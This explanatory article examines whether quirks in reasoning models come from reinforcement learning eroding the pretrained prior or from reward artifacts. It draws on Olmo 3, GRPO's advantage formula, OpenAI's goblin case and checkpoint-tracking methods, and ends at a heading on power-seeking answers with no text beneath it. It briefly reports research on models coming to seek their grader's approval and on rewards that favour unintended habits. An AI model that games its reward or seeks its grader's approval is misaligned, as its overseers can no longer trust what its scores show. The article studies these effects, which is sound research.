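# Experiments on Open-Weight Models that Separate Erosion of the Pretrained Prior from Reward Artifacts

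## Possible causes of a reasoning model's quirks

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words in total, before it answers. Developers first train a network to predict text, which yields a base model, and then train the base model further until it behaves as an assistant and solves hard problems. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

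Reasoning models often have quirks, which are recurrent behaviours that nobody intended and that can be counted in outputs. A quirk may be an overused word, a stray switch into another language, or a reflexive "No" to a question whose answer is yes. One explanation is that long reinforcement learning wears away the pretrained prior, which is the set of probabilities that the base model gives to possible continuations and to the kinds of writer or character it can imitate. Another is that some part of the reward favours the quirk. Developers will restrain the reinforcement learning if they believe the first explanation and look for a faulty reward if they believe the second.

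Researchers can test these explanations on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the published experiments had other purposes, so their results need careful interpretation here.

### The training stages

The Olmo 3 family is a convenient guide to the stages of training because the Allen Institute for AI published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages that matter here: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One school exercise can illustrate all four: "A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils are in 7 boxes?"

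Pretraining adjusts the network to make each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text more probable. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues whatever document it is given. For the pencil exercise, plausible continuations include "84", a second exercise about crayons (because the text looks like a worksheet), and a forum reply refusing to do someone else's homework. The pretrained prior is the full set of such continuations and their probabilities.

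Olmo 3's base training includes a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", to which the team deliberately added instruction data and reasoning traces. A base model trained this way has already seen text that looks like an assistant's output, so its prior doesn't come purely from human writing.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them. In an open recipe for OLMo 2 1B, a smaller, older model, the SFT loss is the ordinary next-token loss, counted only on the assistant's part of the text (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026). For the pencil exercise, the example might read "Each box holds 12 pencils, so 7 boxes hold 7 × 12 = 84." The loss treats every word of the example alike, so the model learns the manner along with the answer. The examples for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, contain machine-written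 reasoning traces, so the manner it learns is partly that of other language models.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The loss raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and it needs no new samples from the model. To train Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the better responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the worse ones from a much smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the large model's responses had made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' responses still improved it. DPO also trains on any consistent difference between the two sets of responses besides quality, such as length or tone.

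Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't use example responses. The model writes several responses, and a program compares each final number with the correct answer, 84. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on style. But Olmo 3's final stage, with roughly 100,000 prompts, also covers general chat, where another language model judges each response and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The judge's stylistic preferences can directly affect that score. The label "RLVR" in a model's documentation therefore doesn't establish whether the reward depended on style.

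### GRPO's advantage

Many RLVR recipes use a method called GRPO, or variants of it. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and its central idea is to score each response against others to the same prompt. For a group of responses with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the "advantage" of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Suppose the model answers the pencil exercise four times and gets it right twice:

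| Response | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 84 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | 74 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 19 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

If two of four responses earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, the mean is 0.5. Every squared deviation is 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing each deviation by it gives advantages of ±1. This calculation follows *Dr. MAS* (2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, N. Software that divides by N − 1 gives advantages of about ±0.87. If all four responses earn the same reward, the model can't learn anything from comparing them, and Olmo 3's code discards the group.

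Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Suppose two correct responses contain "let me double-check" and the others don't. The update then makes the phrase more likely, even though the verifier didn't evaluate it. Over many prompts, a phrase unrelated to correctness appears in both correct and incorrect responses, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. But a reward for correct answers can keep reinforcing a phrase that tends to accompany them, whether or not the phrase helped produce them.

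Details of the formula change the size of these pushes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. If only one of them is right, that response's advantage is about 7.9, so whatever it happened to contain gets a large boost. Ettinger and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. Without that division, the one correct response gets an advantage of 0.98, and the four pencil responses get ±0.5.

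Length is another example. The original loss averages over the tokens of each response, so it penalizes each token of a wrong 400-token response a quarter as much as each token of a wrong 100-token response, even though both receive the same reward. Olmo 3's version avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch.

GRPO also came with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in the OLMo 2 1B recipe. Olmo 3 has no such penalty because its developers wanted less restricted updates, and they saw no over-optimisation or instability without it. The choice of reference matters for the erosion hypothesis. The reference is usually the model after SFT, so even a strong penalty ties the trained model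 to an assistant's habits, and only indirectly to the base model.

### The persona selection model

The idea that post-training could erode something depends on an account of what the base model contributes to the finished assistant. The best-known account is *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah. They argue that to predict text well, a model must learn to simulate the people and characters who produce it. They call these simulated characters personas. Post-training then refines one of them, "the Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character. The researchers credit the underlying idea to earlier writers and claim only to have named it and gathered the evidence.

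*The persona selection model* states its account formally in terms of probability. Pretraining gives the language model a distribution over personas, and so hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is evidence that adds weight to hypotheses that predicted the response and takes weight from those that predicted the opposite. In the pencil case, training on the worked solution favours a patient tutor over the irritated forum user. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and chance affect which version of the Assistant appears. The account also allows post-training to teach new skills, such as the syntax of a particular company's tools, which no persona in the pretraining text could have known.

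This explains some odd results. A model trained to use archaic bird names may go on to state that the United States has 38 states, presumably because a writer who uses such names is probably from the nineteenth century. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found evidence inside the networks. It extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, using checkpoints from early in pretraining, and found that these directions still steered the same traits in the fully post-trained model.

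Selection does not explain everything, and Marks and colleagues report evidence against the strictest version of that account. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a request for help with poisoning a water supply, and had the model continue the user's text from the point where the coin lands. It wrote "heads", the harmless outcome, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability, so post-training had changed predictions even for text outside the Assistant's own lines.

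The paper gives two reasons why the persona account holds now, and expects much more reinforcement learning to affect them differently. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. The paper calls this poorly understood and cites results on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seem to acquire chess-puzzle skill from scratch. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human text, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go. If post-training can teach new behaviour, much more of it leaves more room for behaviour that belongs to no persona and moves the finished model further from its base. The paper therefore expects this reason to weaken over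 time.

The second reason is that once a network can simulate characters, adapting one is an easier way to fit the post-training data than building something new. The effect of scale is less certain here. The argument would fail if training moved to tasks that no human-like character fits, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories. However, text about earlier chatbots keeps entering the pretraining data, which gives later models a ready-made AI character to adapt.

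Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, raises the same concern about longer and more intensive post-training. The full post offers one observation against it. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but the post's three authors, who work closely with one company's models, had no sense that the persona model had become a worse predictor of how assistants behave. They present this as an intuition, and it should carry about that much weight. They also think it plausible that the persona model will become much less useful later. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) frames the issue as a measurable question of how much of a post-trained model's behaviour one can understand by questioning the base model.

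### Four candidate causes

Prior erosion is a general loss of the pretrained prior through further training, and quirks are one symptom of it. Because the loss is general, if erosion is the cause, unrelated quirks should tend to increase together, the model should get worse at imitating writers unlike the Assistant, and the exact content of the reward should matter less than the amount of training. Erosion overlaps with the worry about personas but is distinct from it, because a model can keep a recognisable character and still overuse a particular word.

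A reward artifact is a quirk that grows because the reward, or the loss computed from it, favours it directly or as a side effect. The reward would directly favour exclamation marks if a chat judge gave higher scores to responses that used them. As a side effect, a double-check phrase can spread because it tends to appear in correct answers, and wrong answers can grow longer because the loss penalizes long ones less. If a quirk is a reward artifact, changing the responsible term should stop its growth and leave the model's other habits roughly as they were.

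Amplification is the growth of a tendency that the starting model already had. It explains where a habit came from but not what made it grow, so it can occur alongside either of the causes above. In a sense, reinforcement learning nearly always involves some amplification, because a phrase that the model never writes can never receive an advantage. Amplification is therefore informative only when the habit was already noticeable in the starting model.

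The last candidate is imprint of the SFT data, in which the model copies a habit from the example responses. Evidence that SFT data leave quirks comes mainly from studies that follow a trait across checkpoints. Developers expect such quirks. For example, the Olmo 3 team filtered mentions of other developers, excessive repetition, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters out of its SFT data. In the preference data, the team applied the filter for mentions of other developers only to the better response of each pair.

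The four causes are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. The researchers suspect a strong bias towards "No" on simple yes-or-no arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. That bias could come from web text full of trick questions, from SFT examples that correct a user's mistakes, or from a reward that favoured scepticism. General damage to the model would also make it contradict itself outright. Distinguishing these causes requires the earlier checkpoints, the training data or the reward.

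### OpenAI's goblin inquiry

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes the clearest public case of a quirk traced to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%.

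That seemed harmless until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common and a second analysis found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could then choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit wasn't just an internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. General erosion of the prior doesn't predict such a concentration either. But the Nerdy system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) asked for playful language, so up to this point the prompt alone might have been responsible.

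The decisive evidence came from responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

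The reward applied only under the Nerdy personality prompt, but OpenAI found that the rate of goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. This bears on the claim that reinforcement learning splits a model's personas by context, since here the habit also appeared where the reward didn't apply. The goblin rate also rose in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in that model's SFT data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a loop in which rewarded responses contain the tic, the model produces more responses like them, and some of those become SFT data for further training.

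So the standard example of a reward artifact is also an example of SFT imprint. The reward probably also amplified an existing tendency somewhat, since the model must have occasionally mentioned goblins before any reward could favour them.

The evidence is good but has gaps. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the responses mentioning creatures scored. Responses with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general and increased goblin mentions as a side effect. That would still count as a reward artifact. To fix the problem, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. It reported no run that removed only the reward signal, which would show how much the reward contributed by itself.

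### Why outsiders cannot repeat it on a closed model

People outside OpenAI could see its models' habit of mentioning goblins, and for a few days they could see the fix without the explanation. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* recounts how OpenAI posted Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5 on a public code site. The instructions twice banned mentioning goblins and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders could also have compared the number of goblin mentions across releases, or between the Nerdy personality and the default.

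None of that identifies the cause. The inquiry used production traffic sorted by personality, the responses written during reinforcement learning, the score each reward signal gave them, mention rates at successive points in training, and the SFT data. For a closed model, the company holds all of these. Comparing releases is a poor substitute because the base model, the data and the rewards may all change between releases. An outsider also can't retrain the model with one ingredient removed.

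Open models let other researchers repeat this kind of work. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that tested whether models come to care about pleasing their grader as RLVR goes on. One person on a training course could attempt this on Olmo 3 because its developers had published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3. This doesn't refute the original finding, since the models and their training differ, but anyone who doubts the Olmo result can check it on the same checkpoints. Qwen 3 32B was one of the strongest open-weight models of its size when Olmo 3 came out, but it could not have been used for this comparison because its developers have not published its base model.

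## Choosing open models and measuring how far reinforcement learning moved them

To repeat OpenAI's goblin inquiry on an open model, a researcher needs the base model, intermediate checkpoints, training prompts and reward code as well as the finished weights. The base model is needed to establish what the prior was. Checkpoints from the end of SFT and the end of DPO show which stage introduced a quirk, and checkpoints from partway through reinforcement learning show how it grew. With the training prompts and reward code, the researcher can sample fresh responses, score them and check whether the ones with the quirk score higher, the comparison that settled the goblin case. If a language model did some of the scoring, the researcher also needs that model and its instructions.

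### The contents of five open releases

Olmo 3 comes closest to the full list. Ettinger and colleagues released base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, all intermediate checkpoints from base training, separate datasets for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the training code and logs. They describe the post-training release more loosely, as including every stage and checkpoint, so it's worth confirming that a particular mid-training checkpoint exists before designing an experiment around it.

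The Olmo release also includes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which was made by extending the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think 32B, so comparing the two comes close to varying only the amount of reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models were trained with RLVR directly from the 7B base, without SFT or DPO, in separate versions for maths, code, instruction following and a general mix. A quirk in one of these models can't come from SFT examples, although it could still come from the instruction data in midtraining.

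Tülu 3, an earlier project from the same institute, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The institute published the SFT, DPO and final models along with its data and code. Meta has not published the pretraining data, so outsiders can't check how common a phrase was in it.

SimpleRL-Zoo (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of models trained from open bases, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, using only reinforcement learning. Its developers also published the code and training problems. Because the models had no supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the effects of the reward are easier to isolate. However, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found only one SimpleRL release for each of three bases, with no intermediate checkpoints.

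INTELLECT-3 is better suited to new training runs than to reconstructing an old one. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* lists the model, the reinforcement-learning framework, the complete recipe and a large set of training environments. These environments are tasks packaged with their scoring. The team ran SFT and reinforcement learning on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, another developer's base model.

Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection AI, is attractive because it was trained with so much reinforcement learning. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reported the release of its weights on 16 October 2026. The headline of Deutscher (2026), *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, also mentions recipes, but that word can mean anything from a written description to runnable reward code.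 Until a researcher has found the base weights, earlier checkpoints and reward code among the published files, it is safest to assume that the release contains only the final model and a description of its training.

| Release | Base model | SFT and DPO | Reinforcement learning | Prompts and reward code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Own base, with checkpoints and data | Both stages, with data | Final models and RL-Zero; confirm intermediate checkpoints | Yes |
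| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1, without its pretraining data | Both stages, with data | Final models | Yes |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Open bases from several developers | Neither stage took place | One release for each of three bases | Yes |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | SFT took place; confirm the checkpoint | Final model | Framework, recipe and environments |
| Beam | Confirm in the files | Confirm in the files | Final weights | "Recipes"; confirm in the files |

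Olmo 3 is the obvious first choice for most experiments. Its main weakness is the small scale of its post-training. All the post-training of the original 32B Think model took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, while Beam's reinforcement learning alone ran for four weeks on about ten times as many GPUs, which were also newer.

### Divergence and likelihood

To attribute a quirk to erosion, a researcher needs evidence that the pretrained prior has weakened, preferably from text unrelated to the quirk. It isn't enough that the quirk survives every change to the reward that the researcher tries, because an overlooked reward term or a habit from the SFT data could also cause it.

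The most common measure of overall drift is the KL divergence from the base model. At one position in a text, it is

KL(T‖B) = Σ T(x) ln( T(x) / B(x) )

where x runs over the possible next tokens, T(x) is the trained model's probability for x, and B(x) is the base model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible after a finished step of a calculation, "So" and "Wait". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives each 0.5. Then

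KL(T‖B) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

Identical distributions would give zero. Researchers usually average this quantity over many positions, which can hide a quirk. If one position in a hundred changes as much as this one and the rest don't change at all, the average is about 0.005, even though "Wait" has become five times as likely at that position.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.1 to a word that would begin an irritated forum reply, and training cuts that to 0.001. KL(T‖B) is only about 0.10, because it weights each token by the trained model's probability, which is now tiny for this word. KL(B‖T), which weights tokens by the base model's probabilities, is about 0.37. Erosion is the loss of things the base model could do, so KL(B‖T) on ordinary human text tests for it more directly.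 GRPO's penalty for drift uses KL(T‖B), so the KL figure in a training log will usually be the one less sensitive to erosion.

KL divergence includes every change in a model's probabilities, even greater confidence in the right answer to a sum, so the choice of text matters. Divergence on old letters, recipes and football reports is better evidence of change in the pretrained prior than divergence on maths problems, where training is meant to change the probabilities.

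A related measure is how likely the trained model's text is under the base model. The researcher samples text from the trained model, records −ln B(x) for each token, and averages the results. Over many samples, this average equals KL(T‖B) plus the trained model's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. In the "Wait" example, the average is 1.20, of which 0.51 is divergence and 0.69 is entropy. A high average can therefore mean that the trained model has moved away from the base model, or just that it writes with more variety.

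With this measure, a researcher can list the tokens that were least likely under the base model and get candidate quirks without guessing them in advance. But the measure can miss serious damage. A model that has collapsed into repeating a few common phrases writes text that is likely under the base model, even though it has lost most of what the base model could produce.

### Reinforcement learning against SFT on Qwen3-14B

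Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of drift in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained three models from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems. They trained one with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers. They trained the other two with SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. One SFT model learned from solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, which include long visible reasoning, and the other from solutions written in its non-thinking mode.

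The reinforcement-learning (RL) model stayed much closer to the base than the non-thinking SFT model did. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, its KL divergence from the base was 0.084, against 0.372 for the non-thinking SFT model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. The researchers also ran each model's text through the base model and recorded how far each token had moved in the base's ranking of candidates. The average shift was 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the non-thinking SFT model.

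Individual examples show quirks more clearly. When the prompt asked for an email resigning from a job, the RL model's response had 14 tokens with a changed rank. An SFT model's response had 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and many instances of "Wait". Some of that gap probably reflects length, since a longer response has more tokens that can shift. But these words are habits of written-out mathematical reasoning, which an email doesn't call for. The SFT model had learned from another model's solutions, so the natural explanation is that it picked up the habits from that data.

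Huan and colleagues also measured how far training moved the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They projected the activations onto their two main directions of variation and measured the distance between the averages before and after training.

| | Base | RL | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on maths | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
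| Average score on non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| Activation shift on maths | – | 8.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Activation shift on non-reasoning tasks | – | 36.9 | 38.2 | 113.7 |

On non-reasoning tasks, such as conversational questions and following instructions, the RL model improved while both SFT models got much worse. The RL model also gained more in maths, with less disturbance elsewhere. These results count against the simplest version of the erosion hypothesis, in which reinforcement learning wears away the pretrained prior.

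On non-reasoning tasks, the RL model's activations moved almost as far from the base as the thinking SFT model's did (36.9 against 38.2), even though the two models' scores went in opposite directions. The size of an activation shift therefore doesn't establish whether a model lost anything. By the same measure, Qwen's own finished Qwen3-14B, in non-thinking mode, had moved 129.8 from the base on these tasks. The developer's full post-training changed the model much more than this experiment did, so mild drift in the experiment can't rule out greater damage from full post-training.

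The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the training text, since the RL model learned from its own responses and the SFT models learned from someone else's. A useful extra arm would apply SFT to the base model's own correct solutions. If that model drifted as little as the RL model, the source of the text would matter more than the training method.

Measurements of the weights agree with the KL figures. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT and distillation (here, training on a stronger model's outputs) changed the weights by one to two orders of magnitude more than reinforcement learning did. The size of a weight change is only a crude guide to its effect on behaviour, since a small change to sensitive weights can matter more than a large change elsewhere. The researchers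 also split the change in each weight matrix into components, kept only the largest, and rescaled it to the size of the whole change. Adding this component to the base model recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance.

The study did not count quirks, but its method could be used to test for their source with little compute. A researcher could add only the largest component of the update to the base model and check whether the quirk appears along with the reasoning gains. If the quirk appears only after adding the rest of the update, it is less likely to be a by-product of learning the task.

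### Internal activations and the amount of training

Another way to compare activations is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Tsatsos used it to compare SimpleRL-Zoo models with their base models on prompts from XSTest, a set of 450 questions in which harmless requests ("How can I kill a Python process?") share alarming words with harmful ones. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt.

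Across four base models, the average similarity between a SimpleRL model and its base was at least 0.9998, or an angle of about one degree. DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models were trained by SFT on 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their similarities to the same bases were 0.79 to 0.96, or angles of roughly 16 to 38 degrees.

The study tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, keeps working after the model receives further training. The SimpleRL models had changed too little to test this, so Tsatsos left them out of the main analysis and wrote that they "say nothing about reinforcement learning in general". For the same reason, a SimpleRL model with no quirks is only weak evidence against the erosion hypothesis.

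This run was preliminary and its records are incomplete. For one base model, they don't identify which of three SimpleRL releases was used. The run also measured activations only while the models processed short prompts. Reinforcement learning acts on what a model writes after the prompt, so the activations might diverge more a thousand tokens into a solution. The distilled models do at least show that the measure can detect a substantial difference.

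A large shift can also be misleading, because the information may still be readable afterward. In the distilled models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the base model's probe still worked almost exactly as well on XSTest as before. Directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation looks like part of a general rearrangement that preserved this information.

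Beam underwent far more reinforcement learning than the SimpleRL-Zoo models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its main reinforcement-learning run generated over 100 million rollouts (complete attempts at a task) in four weeks. Reflection believes this was one of the largest runs at any open lab, and Beam's evaluation scores were still rising with more reinforcement learning. If heavy reinforcement learning erodes the prior, the damage should be visible in a model like Beam.

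Beam's finished weights do not come directly from that run, because Reflection trained separate teacher models for capability and safety and then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities the teachers assign to them. Comparing the base model with the finished Beam would therefore mix the effects of midtraining, SFT, reinforcement learning and merging. The number of rollouts is also a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning a model received, since one rollout may be a short arithmetic problem and another a long session of software tool use.

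A quirk that grows with more reinforcement learning could come from either cause, because longer training gives the prior more time to erode and a faulty reward more opportunities to favour the quirk. To separate the two, a researcher could train two copies of a model with different rewards until both have drifted equally far from the base model on unrelated text. The copies should develop similar quirks if erosion is the cause and different ones if the rewards are. This test only works if experimenters report measured drift alongside the number of updates and the learning rate, which few do.

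### Lost abilities

General erosion should damage abilities unrelated to the reward. Average benchmark scores can hide this damage, because a model can forget one fact, learn another and end up with the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers question by question. Its raw measure of forgetting is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it.

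Guessing inflates that share, since a lucky guess before training may become an unlucky one afterwards. For questions with k options and accuracies a₁ before and a₂ after, the researchers subtract

(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

which is the share of such reversals that guessing alone should produce. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 12% of the questions went from right to wrong. Guessing accounts for 0.4/3 × 0.4, or 5.3%, which leaves 6.7% as real forgetting that the unchanged average had concealed. The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A model and its descendant probably share some leanings, so it may subtract too much.

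The study covered nearly 30 pairs of models. Reasoning training that started from a base model mostly caused low forgetting (under 10% of questions), but forgetting was moderate for general knowledge and high for questions about culture. Cultural knowledge is arguably closer than logic puzzles to the variety of human writers in the prior, so erosion might well show up there first. But these benchmarks test only whether a model can recall facts about a culture, which is a different skill from writing like someone who belongs to it.

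Harmon and colleagues pooled SFT and reinforcement learning because the two caused similar forgetting, but in the Qwen3-14B experiment their results were very different. The breadth of the training data probably explains the discrepancy. The SFT models in the Qwen3-14B experiment were trained only on maths, and Harmon and colleagues also found heavy losses after narrow training on code and smaller ones after training on a broad mix. Their study included one model, INTELLECT-2, that went through reinforcement learning and neither forgot nor gained much. They suspect that training had hardly changed it, the same problem as in SimpleRL-Zoo.

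A model can answer incorrectly without having lost the relevant knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with GRPO, appeared to have forgotten a great deal, but when the researchers read its responses, they found that it was mostly failing to follow the prompt and sometimes writing random multilingual text. Switching languages unprompted is itself a quirk, so treating the model's low scores as separate evidence of erosion would count the same fault twice. A fairer test would measure the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which doesn't depend on how it formats its answer.

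Blending a finished model's weights with those of its base can vary the amount of training without new training runs, but it can also damage the model. When Harmon and colleagues tried this on OpenThinker3-7B in the forgetting study, even a small share of the base weights severely reduced performance. A quirk might therefore vanish from a blend only because the blend was damaged.

### Text outside the chat format

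Post-training mostly shapes what a model writes in the Assistant's turn. If the pretrained prior survives, the model should still continue a news story or a computer file much as its base model would. Marks and colleagues report that it usually does. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the text as though the sentence were part of a programming notebook's source file, instead of writing a poem. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again without chat formatting.

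Their coin-flip test quantifies this kind of observation, and its design is worth copying. A coin flip in a user's message decides between two tasks, and, as the previous section described, Claude Sonnet 4.5 heavily favoured the outcome that led to the harmless one. The researchers paired each of five tasks that the model preferred with each of five that it disliked. They ran each pair twice, once with the preferred task on heads and once on tails, for a total of 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 inputs. For each input they compared only the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rescaled to add up to 1.

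Swapping the sides would cancel out a simple habit of writing "heads", so any remaining preference has to come from the tasks. The model was continuing the user's words, a position that post-training rarely covers, so the result concerns the prior more than the Assistant's behavior. The preference held across these inputs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not in its base model.

Marks and colleagues think that such observations do little to decide between accounts of what post-training does to a model. But the direction of the change is relevant to erosion. General erosion should make predictions about a coin worse in no particular direction, whereas these moved towards what the Assistant would like to happen. That looks more like the Assistant's traits leaking into other text than like damage. The test can't show which stage of training caused the leak, because it compared only the base model with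 the finished one, and outsiders can't repeat it without Claude's base model.

Anyone could run the same kind of test on Olmo 3's base, SFT, DPO and final models. The experimenter would first need to find out which tasks the final model prefers by offering it choices in ordinary conversation. It would also help to include pairs where the model prefers neither task. The probabilities for these pairs should stay near one half, so a departure would suggest a more general distortion.

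The same idea works for a verbal tic, such as an overused word. A researcher can cut off news stories, recipes and forum threads in mid-sentence, have each checkpoint continue them, and count how often the word appears. If it becomes more common only in the Assistant's replies, training has changed how one character talks. If it also becomes more common in the continuations, the change has spread to text that was not scored during training.

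## Tracking a trait across training checkpoints

To follow a quirk through training, an experimenter first fixes a set of prompts, the system prompt, the decoding settings (such as temperature and maximum length) and the rule for deciding whether a response shows the quirk. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts. The experimenter then plots prevalence, the share of responses with the quirk, against training steps, with a confidence interval around each point.

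The curve applies only to the prompts used to produce it, and small changes in wording can greatly change the results. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The model answered "No" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A curve based on either wording alone would be misleading, so a good prompt set includes several wordings.

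### Counting and sample size

A short program can count an overused word or a switch into another writing system. Traits such as flattery need a judge, usually another language model, whose version and instructions must stay the same across all checkpoints. The judge's input shouldn't identify the checkpoint that produced a response. People should also label a sample of responses from both early and late checkpoints, because a judge that makes more mistakes on one group than the other can create a false trend. Base models need particular care because they aren't trained to use the chat format and often produce malformed answers.

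To tell a prevalence of p₁ from one of p₂, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

responses. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference. For 2% and 4%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

Telling 20% from 40% takes only about 80 responses per checkpoint, so rare quirks cost far more to track.

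The formula assumes independent responses, but responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. With k responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 1,140 to about 2,170. Adding new prompts therefore improves precision more than sampling extra responses to old ones. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint recovers some precision, because the experimenter can compare checkpoints prompt by prompt.

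### Power-seeking answers in Olmo 3

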